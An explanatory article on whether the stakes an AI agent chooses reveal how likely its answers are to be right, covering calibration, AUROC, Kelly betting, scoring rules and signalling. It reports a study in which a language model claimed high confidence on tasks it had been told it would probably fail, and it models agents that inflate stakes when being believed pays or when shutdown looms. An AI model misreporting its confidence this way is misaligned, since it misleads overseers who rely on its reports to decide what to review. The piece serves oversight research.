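# Do the stakes an AI agent chooses show how likely it is to be right?

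## Stakes, stated confidence and being right: what is being compared

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that carries out multi-step tasks with little human help. It may read files, run commands and write code before submitting a result. The overseer, whoever is responsible for the agent's work, often has no time to check every result and so looks for a sign of which ones are right. One possible sign is *stated confidence*, the probability of being right that the agent reports when asked. Another is the *stake*, the amount the agent chooses to risk losing if its answer is wrong. Economists and psychologists have long treated stakes as evidence of what people believe, and researchers now try them on language models too.

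For example, a coding agent might work through a list of bugs with a budget of 100 credits. It stakes some credits on each patch (a proposed change to the code) and states a probability that the patch works. It gets back twice its stake if the patch works and nothing if it fails. It might submit one patch with a stated confidence of 92% and a stake of 3 credits, then another at 75% with a stake of 25. The overseer can review only one patch in five, and the rest go into the product unread. She should review the 75% patch first if she goes by stated confidence, but the 92% patch first if she goes by the stake.

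Reviewers are in short supply. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a company that had set out to double its output with AI, and found that the load on each code reviewer doubled. As *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models* (2026) explains, an overseer with no filter can either act on every answer and let the errors through, or read every answer and slow the agent to human speed. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, describe the obvious filter for code, which is to send patches with a low estimated chance of success to people and accept the rest automatically. They also tested how reliable such estimates are on 100 large programming tasks. A copy of the model GPT-5.2-Codex that reviewed the finished patches put their chance of success at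 73% on average, but only 35% worked.

### Three kinds of commitment

A *commitment* is any act that makes the agent lose something if it is wrong. The simplest example is staking credits, where the agent finishes its answer and then picks how much to risk on it. An agent can also stake something other than money, such as time. In *Time-sensitive prefrontal involvement in associating confidence with task performance illustrates metacognitive introspection*, monkeys chose a picture and then kept pressing it for as long as they were willing to wait for a drink of water. They got the water only if the choice was right and they held on long enough. Waiting on a wrong choice wasted their time, so the length of the wait served as a stake.

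An agent also commits itself when it answers a question but could have *abstained*, or declined to answer, usually for a payoff of zero. Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, gave small models this choice, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and zero for abstaining. An agent that wants points should answer only if its *credence*, the probability it actually assigns to being right, is above two thirds. Its choice therefore shows only whether its credence is above that threshold. Such a crude signal can still be informative. In *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination*, monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, and on half the trials they could take a smaller, certain reward instead. They were more accurate when they turned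 down the certain reward than when they didn't have that option.

An agent also spends minutes, tool calls and tokens (the chunks of text that a model reads and writes) on finding the answer. These are gone whether or not the answer is right, so they count as a commitment only in the loose sense that the agent can make up for them only if a right answer is rewarded. They are also harder to interpret, because an agent may work for an hour on a patch either because the patch is promising or because it is going badly. If the coding agent spends 400,000 tokens on a patch and then stakes 2 credits on it, one could call both figures an investment, but they may well support opposite conclusions about whether the patch is right.

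### Why overseers look to stakes

The coding agent can state 92% confidence as easily as 60%. If it gains something whenever the overseer accepts a patch, it has a reason to state 92% every time. A stake seems to fix this, because an agent that bluffs will lose credits more often than one that does not.

Immanuel Kant called betting the usual touchstone of firm belief in a passage of the *Critique of Pure Reason*, reprinted in Econlib's *Kant on Betting* (2014). He noticed that someone who speaks with complete assurance may be willing to bet one ducat but not ten. *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, gives a modern version of the idea. It argues that willingness to bet signals honest belief because a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs someone who knows.

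A statement with no stakes behind it can still be informative. In *Cheap Talk*, Farrell and Rabin (1996) imagine a firm that must give a worker, Sally, either a demanding or an undemanding job without knowing her ability. If she is happy only in the job that fits her ability, she has no reason to lie, and the firm can ask her. If the demanding job pays better and she wants it whatever her ability, the firm learns nothing when she says she is able. The case for relying on stakes rather than talk therefore depends on what the speaker gains by being believed.

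An agent whose maker earns a fee on every task resembles the Sally who wants the better-paid job regardless. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model such an agent. It collects its fee whether the task succeeds or fails, so it can lose only its reputation. They prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium in the two-round game. If the user took every report as honest, she would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck, so the agent could bluff without harming its reputation. They then put a language model in the agent's role and told the model its true chance of success, so that ignorance could not explain a false report. The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail.

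The payment rule determines whether a signal is costly, and it matters little whether the agent writes a percentage or stakes credits. If an overseer pays by a *proper scoring rule*, under which reporting one's true credence gives the highest expected payment, misreporting a percentage is costly too. A stake can also cost the agent nothing. Marginal Revolution's *Bets and Beliefs* describes a bettor who had hedged so that he could not lose, so his bets revealed nothing about his beliefs. A coding agent whose credits refill every morning is in much the same position.

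A larger assumption is that the agent cares about losing at all. Someone who loses 25 dollars has 25 dollars less to spend, but it is unclear what a language model loses with 25 credits. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) investigates this experimentally. Its models choose between gambles and sure amounts of tokens, here a play currency. They are first told that the final total will determine a recipient's supply of processor cores, how strongly the experimenters steer its later behaviour, or a person's payment in dollars.

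Results from neighbouring experiments give some reason for doubt:

- In *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a prompt full of persuasive talk about incentives changed the rate of verified success by −3.3 percentage points in one set-up and by zero in another, neither distinguishable from chance.
- In *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026), the threat of losing money raised one model's rating of its own motivation from about 81 to 89, and its performance did not improve.
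- In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), a mere change in the units of the payoffs, with no consequence for anyone, moved cooperation by up to 0.636, and five models moved in different and often opposite directions.

The first two experiments are about effort, and an agent that cannot try harder might still stake less when it is unsure. The units experiment is a bigger problem for reading stakes as the models' response to a loss, because it suggests that the models respond to the figures in the prompt.

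A stake might still be useful. In *Going All-In on LLM Accuracy* (2025), language models bet play money, and their larger bets were right more often. Perhaps a model learns from human writing that people risk more when they are sure, and copies that pattern without caring about losses. The usual theory of why stakes are informative would then be wrong about the model, but an overseer could still use its stakes. She would first have to check that its answers were right more often when it staked more.

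### Calibration and discrimination

Before she can count, she needs to distinguish two properties of a signal. *Calibration* is how closely confidence matches accuracy. If it is perfect, answers given 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. *Discrimination* is how well the signal separates right answers from wrong ones, whatever its average level. Here are ten patches, six of which work, with two possible sets of stated confidence and a set of stakes.

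| Patch | Result | Report A | Report B | Stake (credits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | works | 90% | 60% | 25 |
| 2 | works | 90% | 60% | 20 |
| 3 | works | 90% | 60% | 15 |
| 4 | fails | 80% | 60% | 12 |
| 5 | works | 90% | 60% | 10 |
| 6 | works | 90% | 60% | 7 |
| 7 | fails | 80% | 60% | 5 |
| 8 | fails | 80% | 60% | 3 |
| 9 | works | 90% | 60% | 2 |
| 10 | fails | 80% | 60% | 1 |

Report A follows an example about a person taking a quiz in Fleming and Lau (2014), *How to measure metacognition*. Its confidence figures average 86% when only 60% of the patches work, so it is badly calibrated, but every working patch gets a higher figure than every failing one. Report B comes from Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*. It is perfectly calibrated, but its figures don't help distinguish working patches from failing ones.

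The standard measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that a random right answer gets a higher signal than a random wrong one, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. Six working patches and four failing ones make 24 pairs to compare. Report A puts the working patch higher in all 24, so its AUROC is 1. Report B ties on every pair and scores 0.5. The stakes order 19 pairs correctly, which gives 0.79. The AUROC can compare stakes in credits with confidence in percentages because it uses only the order of the signals. Stakes have no calibration of their own because they are not probabilities.

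Suppose the overseer reads the two patches with the lowest signal. If she uses Report A, she catches two failures. If she uses the stakes, she reads patches 9 and 10 and catches one. Report B gives her no basis for choosing, so she has to pick two at random, which catches 0.8 failures on average. She therefore needs discrimination to choose which patches to review. Calibration helps her decide whether reviewing two of the ten is enough. Report A would lead her to expect 1.4 failures in the batch, when there are four.

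Calibration is also much easier to repair than the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) looks at *log-probability confidence*, the probability that a model's output distribution gives to the answer it chose. For GPT-4.1, this averaged 97% over 554 answers, of which 53% were right. Rescaling removed the overconfidence, while the AUROC, which measures how well confidence separates right from wrong, went from 0.644 to 0.623, a difference that chance could explain. Ghosh and colleagues found a real counterpart to Report B. After rescaling, their models' stated confidence stayed close to the models' average accuracy. It had a smaller calibration error than the agreement among ten sampled answers to the same question, but it separated right from wrong only about half as well.

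An overseer needs a high AUROC to filter out wrong answers without losing many right ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a model that is wrong 25% of the time and must cut its errors to 5% by withholding doubtful answers. At an AUROC of 0.71 it withholds 52% of its right answers, and at 0.85 about 28%. The loss falls below 5% only at 0.95 or more. They report that signals from language models mostly score between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. The coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues studied scored between 0.51 and 0.58 when they judged finished patches in the ordinary way.

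Comparing scores from different studies can mislead. Fleming and Lau point out that the same person will seem better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones on an easy task than on a hard one, and Servajean and Servajean (2026) give the same warning about language models in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*. If stakes score 0.80 on one set of questions and stated confidence scores 0.70 on another, that does not show that stakes are the better signal. A fair comparison takes both signals from the same agent on the same answers.

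### Two tests

The *prediction test* checks whether the stake predicts correctness at all. A stake passes if its AUROC is reliably above 0.5 or, more simply, if answers with large stakes are right more often than answers with small ones. With 100 tasks, a score of 0.58 could still be due to chance, because the 95% interval that Kaddour and colleagues give for GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates on finished patches runs from 0.46 to 0.70.

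The *added-information test* checks whether the stake helps predict if the agent is right once the overseer knows its stated confidence. She compares work submitted at the same stated confidence. Suppose the agent has submitted 200 patches, all at a stated 90%. The stake adds information if 85% of the heavily staked patches work and 55% of the lightly staked ones do, but not if 70% work in both groups. In the table above, the stakes add information to Report B but not to Report A.

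A stake can predict whether an answer is right without adding any information to the agent's stated confidence. If an agent stakes one credit for every ten points of stated confidence, the two signals have exactly the same AUROC, and the overseer learns nothing new from the stake. A stake with a lower AUROC than stated confidence can still help if it is wrong on different answers. Comparing the two AUROCs therefore does not settle whether to collect both signals.

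In practice, a model's stated confidence can disagree with its choices. The models that Ghosh and colleagues tested stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 responses. When the scoring took away two points for an error, they passed on 26.8% of those same questions. The choice to pass may add information beyond stated confidence, but the disagreement could also be noise. The choice would add information only if the models passed mainly on questions they would have got wrong.

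### A right answer and a profitable bet

Stakes are harder to interpret than stated confidence because a good bet need not be on a likely outcome. Suppose a market sells for 10 cents a ticket that pays a dollar if some event happens, and an agent puts the chance at 30%. The ticket is worth 30 cents to the agent, so it should buy, even though it expects to lose its money seven times in ten. If a ticket on another event costs 95 cents and the agent puts the chance at 95%, it has no reason to buy, despite being nearly sure the event will happen. The agent's stake depends on its *edge*, the difference between its credence and the probability implied by the odds.

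Marginal Revolution used this in 2012, when the forecaster Nate Silver offered to bet a critic on the American presidential election. Silver's model put the odds on Barack Obama at between 3 and 4 to 1. The post argued that Silver should be willing to take either side at those odds, and could choose by tossing a coin. A bet on Obama's opponent at those odds would not have meant Silver expected Obama to lose.

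In the coding example, every stake pays even money, so the agent's edge rises and falls with its credence, and a larger stake should mean a patch more likely to work. If the overseer instead pays four credits for each credit staked on the hardest bugs, to encourage attempts, the break-even probability on those bugs drops to 20%. An agent with a credence of 40% then has a large edge and good reason to stake heavily, even though it expects its patch to fail.

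## What a bet reveals in theory

### Measuring belief by betting

The Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey laid the groundwork for inferring beliefs from bets in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He wrote that the established method was to offer a person bets and find the lowest odds she would accept. If she will pay up to 70 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if a claim is true, her credence in the claim is 0.7. Ramsey also counted everyday actions as bets, so that anyone who walks to the station is betting that a train will run. In the same sense, an agent that submits a patch when it could have kept working is betting that the patch is correct.

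Ramsey thought the method was sound but inexact, because an extra dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, some people enjoy gambling and others hate it, and the offer of a bet may change what the person thinks. To avoid the problem with money, he measured value first. He looked for a claim that the person does not care about for its own sake and is equally willing to bet on either side of, so her credence in it must be one half. If she has no preference between getting prize B for certain and a gamble that yields A if the claim is true and C if it is false, then B lies halfway between A and C in value to her. Enough such comparisons produce a scale of value.

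Suppose the scale puts three prizes at 0, 60 and 100. She is indifferent between taking the 60 prize and taking a gamble that gives her the 100 prize if a patch works and the 0 prize if it fails. Her credence that the patch works is then 0.6. In *Ramsey's Representation Theorem*, Bradley reconstructs the proof behind this method and argues that the method remains in many ways unsurpassed for measuring partial belief.

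The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti asked a person to name one price for a ticket that pays $1 if a claim is true, and let an opponent decide whether she would buy or sell at that price. If she names a price above her credence, the opponent can sell to her, and if she names one below it, he can buy from her. Either way, she expects to lose money. Her prices must also be consistent with each other. Suppose she prices a ticket on "the patch works" at 70 cents and a ticket on "the patch fails" at 50 cents. The opponent sells her both for $1.20, and together they pay exactly $1, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. An agent can avoid a Dutch book and still be badly wrong. If the patch is broken but the agent prices "the patch works" at 99 cents and "the patch fails" at 1 cent, no opponent can guarantee a profit without knowing more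 about the code.

Ramsey and de Finetti varied the odds or the prizes until the person was indifferent. The coding agent's overseer instead keeps the odds at even money and watches how much the agent risks. To infer a credence from that amount, she needs a theory of how much a bettor should stake.

### The Kelly stake

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who gets baseball results over a private wire before they become common knowledge. The teams are evenly matched, so he can still bet at even money. If the wire is always right, he should bet everything he has each time, but if it is sometimes wrong, how much he should bet is less obvious.

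Say the wire is right with probability p = 0.6. Betting everything every time does maximise the gambler's expected money. After 20 bets he has, on average, 38 times what he started with. But the whole of that average comes from about one chance in 27,000 that he wins all 20 bets and multiplies his money a million times. Otherwise he is broke. Kelly therefore looked for the fixed fraction f of capital that makes it grow fastest in the long run. At even money a win multiplies capital by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so the average growth per bet is

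g(f) = p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f).

This is highest where its slope, p/(1 + f) − (1 − p)/(1 − f), equals zero. That happens when p(1 − f) = (1 − p)(1 + f), and solving for f gives

f = 2p − 1.

This fraction is the *Kelly stake* at even odds. With p = 0.6 the gambler stakes a fifth of his capital, which then grows by about 2% per bet. With p = 0.9 he stakes 80%, and at 0.5 or below he stakes nothing. The overseer can turn the formula round:

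p = (1 + f)/2.

If the coding agent has 100 credits and stakes 25 on a patch, its credence is 62.5%. This calculation must use the agent's current balance. An agent with a credence of 70% stakes 40 of its 100 credits. If it loses them, it stakes only 24 of the remaining 60 on the next patch, though it is just as sure of that one.

Kelly wrote that his result requires the gambler to be able to reinvest his winnings, vary his bets, and play for a long time. If the game stops after a known number of bets, Kelly wrote, the best stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune compared with being broke. He also gave the example of a gambler whose wife lets him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest what he wins. That gambler should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

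A coding agent that gets 100 fresh credits each morning and cannot stake its winnings is in the same position. If it wants as many credits as possible, it should put all 100 on the one of its ten patches it thinks most likely to work. The overseer would learn which patch that was, but nothing about the other nine.

### Caution and appetite for risk

Many serious gamblers stake less than the Kelly amount. *KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Bill Benter, who ran a computer betting system on Hong Kong horse races, staked a fraction of it to allow for errors in his own estimates. A smaller stake protects a bettor who overestimates his chances. Suppose he puts his chance of winning an even-money bet at 0.9 when it is really 0.7. If he stakes the full Kelly amount, 80% of his capital, his capital shrinks by about 7% per bet. If he stakes half as much, it grows by about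 9%. If 0.9 had been correct, halving the stake would have reduced his growth rate by about a third.

An overseer who does not know that the agent is betting cautiously will underestimate its credence. At even money, an agent with a credence of 0.9 that bets half the Kelly stake bets 40% of its wealth, and for that stake her formula gives a credence of 0.7. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, prove that staking a fraction λ of the Kelly amount is the same as staking the full amount with a credence of λp + (1 − λ)m, where p is the bettor's credence and m is the probability implied by the odds. At even money m is 0.5, so a half-Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.9 and a full-Kelly bettor with a credence of 0.7 place identical bets. They also show that a half-Kelly bettor with 100 credits bets the same amount as a full-Kelly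 bettor with 50 credits and the same credence, so an overseer who cannot see the agent's balance cannot tell whether it is cautious or has less money.

Sometimes 0.7 is the bettor's actual credence. Beygelzimer and colleagues consider a bettor who treats the market price as evidence. If her own view rests on ten observations and she thinks the market has seen ten others, she should move halfway to the price, which makes her credence 0.7. But if an overseer chose even money for convenience, the odds are not evidence about the patch. An agent that then bets less because it fears running out of credits still has a credence of 0.9.

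Attitudes to risk similarly distort what a stake reveals about an agent's confidence. A Kelly bettor behaves as if every doubling of wealth were equally valuable. People in laboratory wagering tasks are often more risk-averse than that, and a language model could have learned any attitude to risk. The table gives the even-money stakes of four agents that differ only in how they treat risk. The more risk-averse agent values wealth W at −1/W, whereas a Kelly bettor values it at log W.

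| Agent | Stake at credence 0.6 | Stake at credence 0.9 | What the overseer infers from the stake at 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Kelly | 20% | 80% | 0.90 |
| Half Kelly | 10% | 40% | 0.70 |
| More risk-averse | 10% | 50% | 0.75 |
| Maximises expected money | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

An agent that maximises expected money expects to gain f(2p − 1) from staking f at even odds, where p is its credence that its answer is right. When p is above 0.5, the expected gain rises with f, so the agent stakes everything. When p is below 0.5, it stakes nothing. Its stakes therefore show only which side of 0.5 its credence is on, which a choice between answering and abstaining would also show.

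The half-Kelly agent and the more risk-averse agent both stake more when they are surer, so an overseer who only wants to rank patches for review can use their stakes unadjusted. The AUROC is the same as for a full-Kelly bettor with the same credences. But the ranking can be wrong if an agent's caution varies from patch to patch. Suppose the agent stakes the full Kelly amount in a programming language it often uses and half that amount in one it rarely uses. It stakes 50 credits on a familiar patch at a credence of 0.75, and 40 on an unfamiliar one at 0.9. The overseer would then review the unfamiliar patch first because its stake is lower, even though the agent is surer of it.

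### Stakes follow the edge

Kelly's method also works when the odds are not even. Let a ticket cost m and pay 1 if the answer is right, so that m is the probability implied by the odds. A bettor who stakes a fraction f of his wealth gets f/m tickets. If he is right his wealth is multiplied by 1 + f(1 − m)/m, and if he is wrong by 1 − f. The fraction that makes wealth grow fastest is now

f = (p − m)/(1 − m).

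At m = 0.5 this reduces to the earlier formula, 2p − 1. The numerator is the edge. An agent with a credence of 0.40 buying at 0.25 stakes 0.15/0.75, or 20% of its wealth. An agent with a credence of 0.80 buying at 0.78 stakes 0.02/0.22, or 9%. The larger stake is on the answer more likely to be wrong. AI agents that bet on real events routinely face odds like these.

If the overseer records the odds, she can undo this with p = m + f(1 − m), which gives back 0.40 and 0.80. If she sets the odds herself, she can avoid the problem by offering the same odds on every answer.

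Kelly's paper contains another remedy. Kelly let the gambler spread his entire capital over all the possible outcomes, with no house cut, and found that the best share to put on each outcome is its probability, whatever the posted odds. So the overseer could require the agent to divide its whole balance between "right" and "wrong" tickets. An agent with a credence of 0.40 would put 40 of every 100 credits on "right", and an agent with a credence of 0.80 would put 80. The two bets partly cancel out, leaving the ordinary Kelly bet. The agent must still want its credits to grow in Kelly's sense, because an agent that maximises expected money would put everything on the ticket with the higher expected return.

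When the house takes a cut, a stake does not even show that the bettor has an edge on that bet. Suppose a bug is in one of three functions, and an agent's credences are 0.60, 0.35 and 0.05. A ticket on each function pays a dollar if the bug is there, and the tickets cost 50, 40 and 20 cents, which adds up to more than a dollar. By Kelly's rule, the agent should put 35% of its wealth on the first function and 15% on the second, even though a ticket on the second costs 40 cents and is worth only 35 to the agent. The agent buys these tickets as insurance, because they can pay out when its main bet fails.

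Winning money is weak evidence of accuracy too. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an event with a true probability of 0.6, which the market prices at 0.5 and a forecaster puts at 0.9. The forecaster is much further from the truth than the market, but he still makes an expected 10 cents on every 50-cent ticket he buys, because the true probability is also above the market price.

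Whether he gets rich depends on how much he stakes. According to Grady and colleagues, a Kelly bettor's wealth grows only if his probabilities are closer to the truth than the market's, by a standard measure of distance between distributions. The forecaster at 0.9 doesn't meet this condition. He stakes 80% of his wealth each time, and his expected gain is 16% per bet, but over a long run his wealth shrinks by about a quarter per bet.

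### When the stake is the report

With a suitable payment rule, an agent's choice of how much to buy reveals its credence. Suppose an agent can buy any quantity x, between 0 and 1, of a ticket that pays 1 if its answer is right, for a total price of x²/2. If the agent's credence in its answer is p, its expected profit is px − x²/2, which is highest at x = p. This is because each small additional amount of the ticket is worth p per unit to the agent and is priced at x per unit, so the agent should keep buying until x reaches p.

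An agent with a credence of 0.6 should therefore buy 0.6 of a ticket. It gains 0.42 if it is right and loses 0.18 if it is wrong, for an expected profit of 0.18. If it overstates its confidence and buys 0.9, it gains 0.495 or loses 0.405, and its expected profit falls to 0.135. The stake, which is the amount it loses if wrong, is x²/2 for x of a ticket, so it also rises with credence.

Suppose the agent instead writes down a probability x and is fined half the squared error, which is (1 − x)²/2 if it is right and x²/2 if it is wrong. This is the quadratic or Brier score, the best-known proper scoring rule. The two schemes differ only in that the ticket buyer receives an extra 1/2 for a right answer. Since this bonus does not depend on x, the best x is the same in both. In *Proper Scoring Rules with General Preferences*, Chambers, Healy and Lambert (2019) describe a scoring rule as a menu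 of payoffs from which the agent picks one, and note that nobody needs to ask the agent for a belief.

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the general theory in 1971. If we plot the agent's expected profit against its credence p, each quantity x gives a straight line, px − x²/2. The upper edge of all these lines is the curve p²/2, which is the expected profit of an agent that always picks its best x. The line it picks touches the curve at its credence. Any other curve that bends upwards along its whole length can replace p²/2, and each one gives a different proper scoring rule.

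For every proper scoring rule, Gu and colleagues construct a matching bet that depends only on the forecast p and the market price m. For the quadratic rule, the bet is 2(p − m) tickets. They prove that a matching bet has a positive expected profit whenever the forecaster scores better than the market and the market is deep enough to absorb the trade. The Kelly stake does not guarantee this when there are three or more outcomes. With a market price, though, the size of the bet again depends on the edge. The agent with a credence of 0.40 and a price of 0.25 buys 0.30 tickets, while the one with a credence of 0.80 and a price of 0.78 buys 0.04. The quadratic ticket scheme avoids this dependence only because its price starts from zero for every answer.

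The incentive to report accurately is also weak. An agent that misstates its credence by d loses, on average, d²/2 of the ticket's value. On a ticket worth 100 credits, an agent that overstates by 10 percentage points expects to lose half a credit, so it will overstate if it gains more than that by looking confident.

All of this assumes that the agent cares only about its expected payment. Chambers and colleagues show that a risk-averse agent shifts its report towards the one that pays the same whether it is right or wrong. The safe choice is to report 0.5 under the quadratic fine and to buy no tickets under the ticket scheme. An agent with a credence of 0.3 that values wealth W at −exp(−W), a common model of risk aversion, buys 0.25 of a ticket but reports 0.34 under the fine. The purchase understates its credence and the report overstates it, even though the two schemes are equivalent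 for a risk-neutral agent.

Experimenters can elicit a probability in a way that risk aversion does not distort. *Explaining the BDM* recommends a random binary choice mechanism, which it credits to Grether (1981), with a formal study by Karni (2009). The agent states a probability, and a computer then draws a random number r between 0 and 1. If r is higher than the stated probability, the agent enters a lottery that pays a prize with chance r. Otherwise it gets the same prize if its answer is right. Suppose its credence is 0.9 but it states 0.7, and the computer draws 0.8. The agent then has an 80% chance of the prize, when stating 0.9 would have given it a 90% chance. Because there is only one prize, the agent wants the best chance of winning it, whatever its attitude to risk.

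The gain is uncertain in practice. Chambers and colleagues cite experiments in which paying people in lottery tickets, a related way to neutralise risk aversion, did worse than ordinary scoring rules.

### Can a bet define a belief?

A stake can be evidence of an agent's credence, but some philosophers made the stronger claim that having a credence of 0.7 just is being disposed to bet at those odds. Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek rejected this in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagine a Zen monk who has no preferences and so would not care to bet, but who could still think rain more likely than snow. Something similar may hold for a language model, which has a log-probability confidence in its answers whether or not it cares about winning credits.

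One reply is that a bet measures credence but is not itself a credence. The measurement requires an agent that wants the prize, so it fails for the monk but can still be useful for others. In a 1929 postscript, *Probability and Partial Belief*, Ramsey replaced the psychological reading of his earlier essay with a consistency condition on the theory that people act to maximise expected utility. On that view, an overseer should put little weight on one bet and more on whether a single set of credences fits many of the agent's choices.

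A similar defence applies to Dutch book arguments. *Dutch Books, Additivity, and Utility Theory* presents the betting scenario as ideal and artificial. The agent commits itself to bets of any size at the odds it announces, and the opponent knows those odds but nothing about the world that the agent doesn't. The argument can expose an inconsistency in the agent's beliefs even if nobody behaves this way. But the defence supports only the argument about consistency, not conclusions about real stakes, which agents choose under quite different conditions.

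Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane pointed out in *State-Dependent Utilities* (1990) that a bet's prize may be worth more to an agent in one state of the world than in another. Suppose credits are twice as valuable to the coding agent when its patch fails, because it then has to pay for another attempt. If its credence that the patch works is 0.8, it compares 0.8 × 1 with 0.2 × 2, and will accept small bets on the patch working only at prices below two thirds of the payout. An agent with a credence of two thirds that values credits equally in both states would do the same, so no set of choices between such bets can distinguish the two agents.

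The overseer can reduce the problem by settling the bets in something that is no more useful to the agent after a failure than after a success. Even if she cannot, the order of the agent's stakes stays the same as long as the same two-to-one ratio applies to every patch.

*The interference problem for the betting interpretation of degrees of belief* develops Ramsey's worry that a bet may change the opinion it is supposed to measure. An agent's credence in a claim can differ from its credence that the claim would be true if the agent bet on it. A coding agent might be 70% sure of a patch and also know that it would run another round of tests if it had credits at risk. Its stake would then reflect the better patch it would produce. This helps an overseer who wants good patches, but it spoils any comparison between stakes and stated confidence. An overseer who wants to make that comparison should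 freeze each patch before mentioning the bet, and should offer a bet on every patch. If she offers bets only on patches that look suspicious, the agent can infer from an offer that its patch looks suspicious.

### Who bears the loss

The formulas above assume that losses affect the agent as fully as gains. Often they don't, a situation economists call limited liability. A trader may receive a bonus in good years and return nothing in bad ones, and the coding agent loses a few credits for a patch that takes up a weekend of the overseer's time.

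Consider an agent that keeps all its gains at even odds but bears only a share k of its losses. It expects to profit from a bet when p is greater than (1 − p)k, that is, when

p > k/(1 + k).

At even odds, an agent that bears all of its losses bets when it thinks its answer is more than 50% likely to be right. If it bears half of them, the threshold falls to about 33%, and if it bears a tenth, to about 9%. In that last case, the overseer could see the agent bet on an answer that it thinks is ten times as likely to be wrong as right.

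The size of the stake loses even more information about the agent's credence. With k = 0.1, a win still multiplies the agent's wealth by 1 + f, but a loss now multiplies it by 1 − 0.1f. Repeating Kelly's calculation gives a best stake of p/k − (1 − p), up to the whole of its wealth. At a credence of 0.10 the agent stakes 10%, at 0.15 it stakes 65%, and from about 0.18 upwards it stakes everything. The stake therefore varies only for credences between about 0.09 and 0.18, and an agent that is 20% sure stakes everything, just as one that is 99% sure does.

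The overseer can fix this by making gains and losses symmetrical again. If she can collect only a tenth of each loss, she should pay out only a tenth of each gain.

An agent may also stake a lot because it has little left to lose. Suppose the overseer shuts down any agent that has fewer than 20 credits at the end of the day, and an agent has 10 when it submits its last patch. It should stake all 10 even if it gives the patch a 30% chance, since winning a smaller stake would still leave it below 20. Kelly excluded this case by assuming that the betting never ends. The stake here shows how badly the agent needs credits and depends very little on its credence.

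### When the agent gains by being believed

In all these cases the agent profits only from the bet, but often it also profits from what the overseer concludes. If she lets heavily backed patches through unread, a large stake benefits the agent apart from the bet's payoff. In the quadratic ticket scheme, suppose each unit of x earns the agent an extra v in future work because the overseer trusts it more. It now maximises px − x²/2 + vx and buys x = p + v, up to the maximum of 1. With v = 0.2, an agent with a credence of 0.5 buys 0.7, and an agent with any credence of 0.8 or more buys 1. The overseer can still rank answers by credence when the stakes are below 1, but she can't rank those with a stake of 1 against each other.

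Michael Spence analysed the general problem in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). In his example, an employer cannot see which applicants are productive. Productive workers are worth 2 to the firm and the others 1. A year of education takes effort equivalent to 0.5 for a productive worker and 1 for the others, and it teaches nothing. The employer offers a wage of 2 to anyone with at least y years of education and 1 to everyone else. If y is between 1 and 2, reaching y years takes effort equivalent to less than 1 for productive workers and more than 1 for the others. Since the education raises the wage by 1, only productive workers study, and the employer can tell the two groups apart.

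A stake can do the same for patches. Suppose the overseer accepts a patch unread if the agent posts a bond, which it forfeits if the patch later fails, and acceptance is worth 10 credits to the agent. With a bond of 30, an agent with a credence of 0.9 that its patch works expects to lose 3 credits, so it posts the bond, while an agent with a credence of 0.5 expects to lose 15 and declines. Both would post a bond of 15, and neither would post one of 120. In general, an agent posts a bond s for a benefit B only if its credence is above 1 − B/s. If acceptance becomes worth 25 credits, the threshold for a bond of 30 drops to 0.17, and both agents would post it.

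Spence's argument requires the signal to be less of a burden for better candidates. A forfeit for failure meets this condition only if the agent really bears the loss. The agent must also know how good its work is, because an agent wrongly convinced that its patch works will post the bond as readily as one that is right. Finally, the employer's expectations have to hold. If employers attach no meaning to education, nobody has a reason to study, and employers learn nothing about candidates from it.

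Poker players, too, bet partly to affect what others believe, and there larger bets can be less honest. In a standard model, a pot of P is on the table. One player knows whether her hand wins or loses and bets b. Her opponent holds a middling hand that beats only a bluff. He can fold and give up the pot, or call by putting in b himself, in which case he wins P + b against a bluff and loses b against a real hand. If a share β of her bets are bluffs, he breaks even on calling when β(P + b) = (1 − β)b, which gives

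β = b/(P + 2b).

She should bluff just that often. If she bluffed less, he would always fold, and she could profit from extra bluffs. If she bluffed more, he would always call, and her bluffs would lose. A quarter of her bets are bluffs when she bets half the pot, a third when she bets the whole pot, and 40% when she bets twice the pot. She can bluff more often with a large bet because he has to risk more to call.

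The model assumes two players who both play perfectly, one round of betting, and a bettor who knows for certain whether she is ahead and has enough losing hands to bluff with. It also assumes that the caller must match the bet, which does not carry over easily to an overseer. The overseer spends time reviewing a patch, and the amount of time does not depend on what the agent staked.

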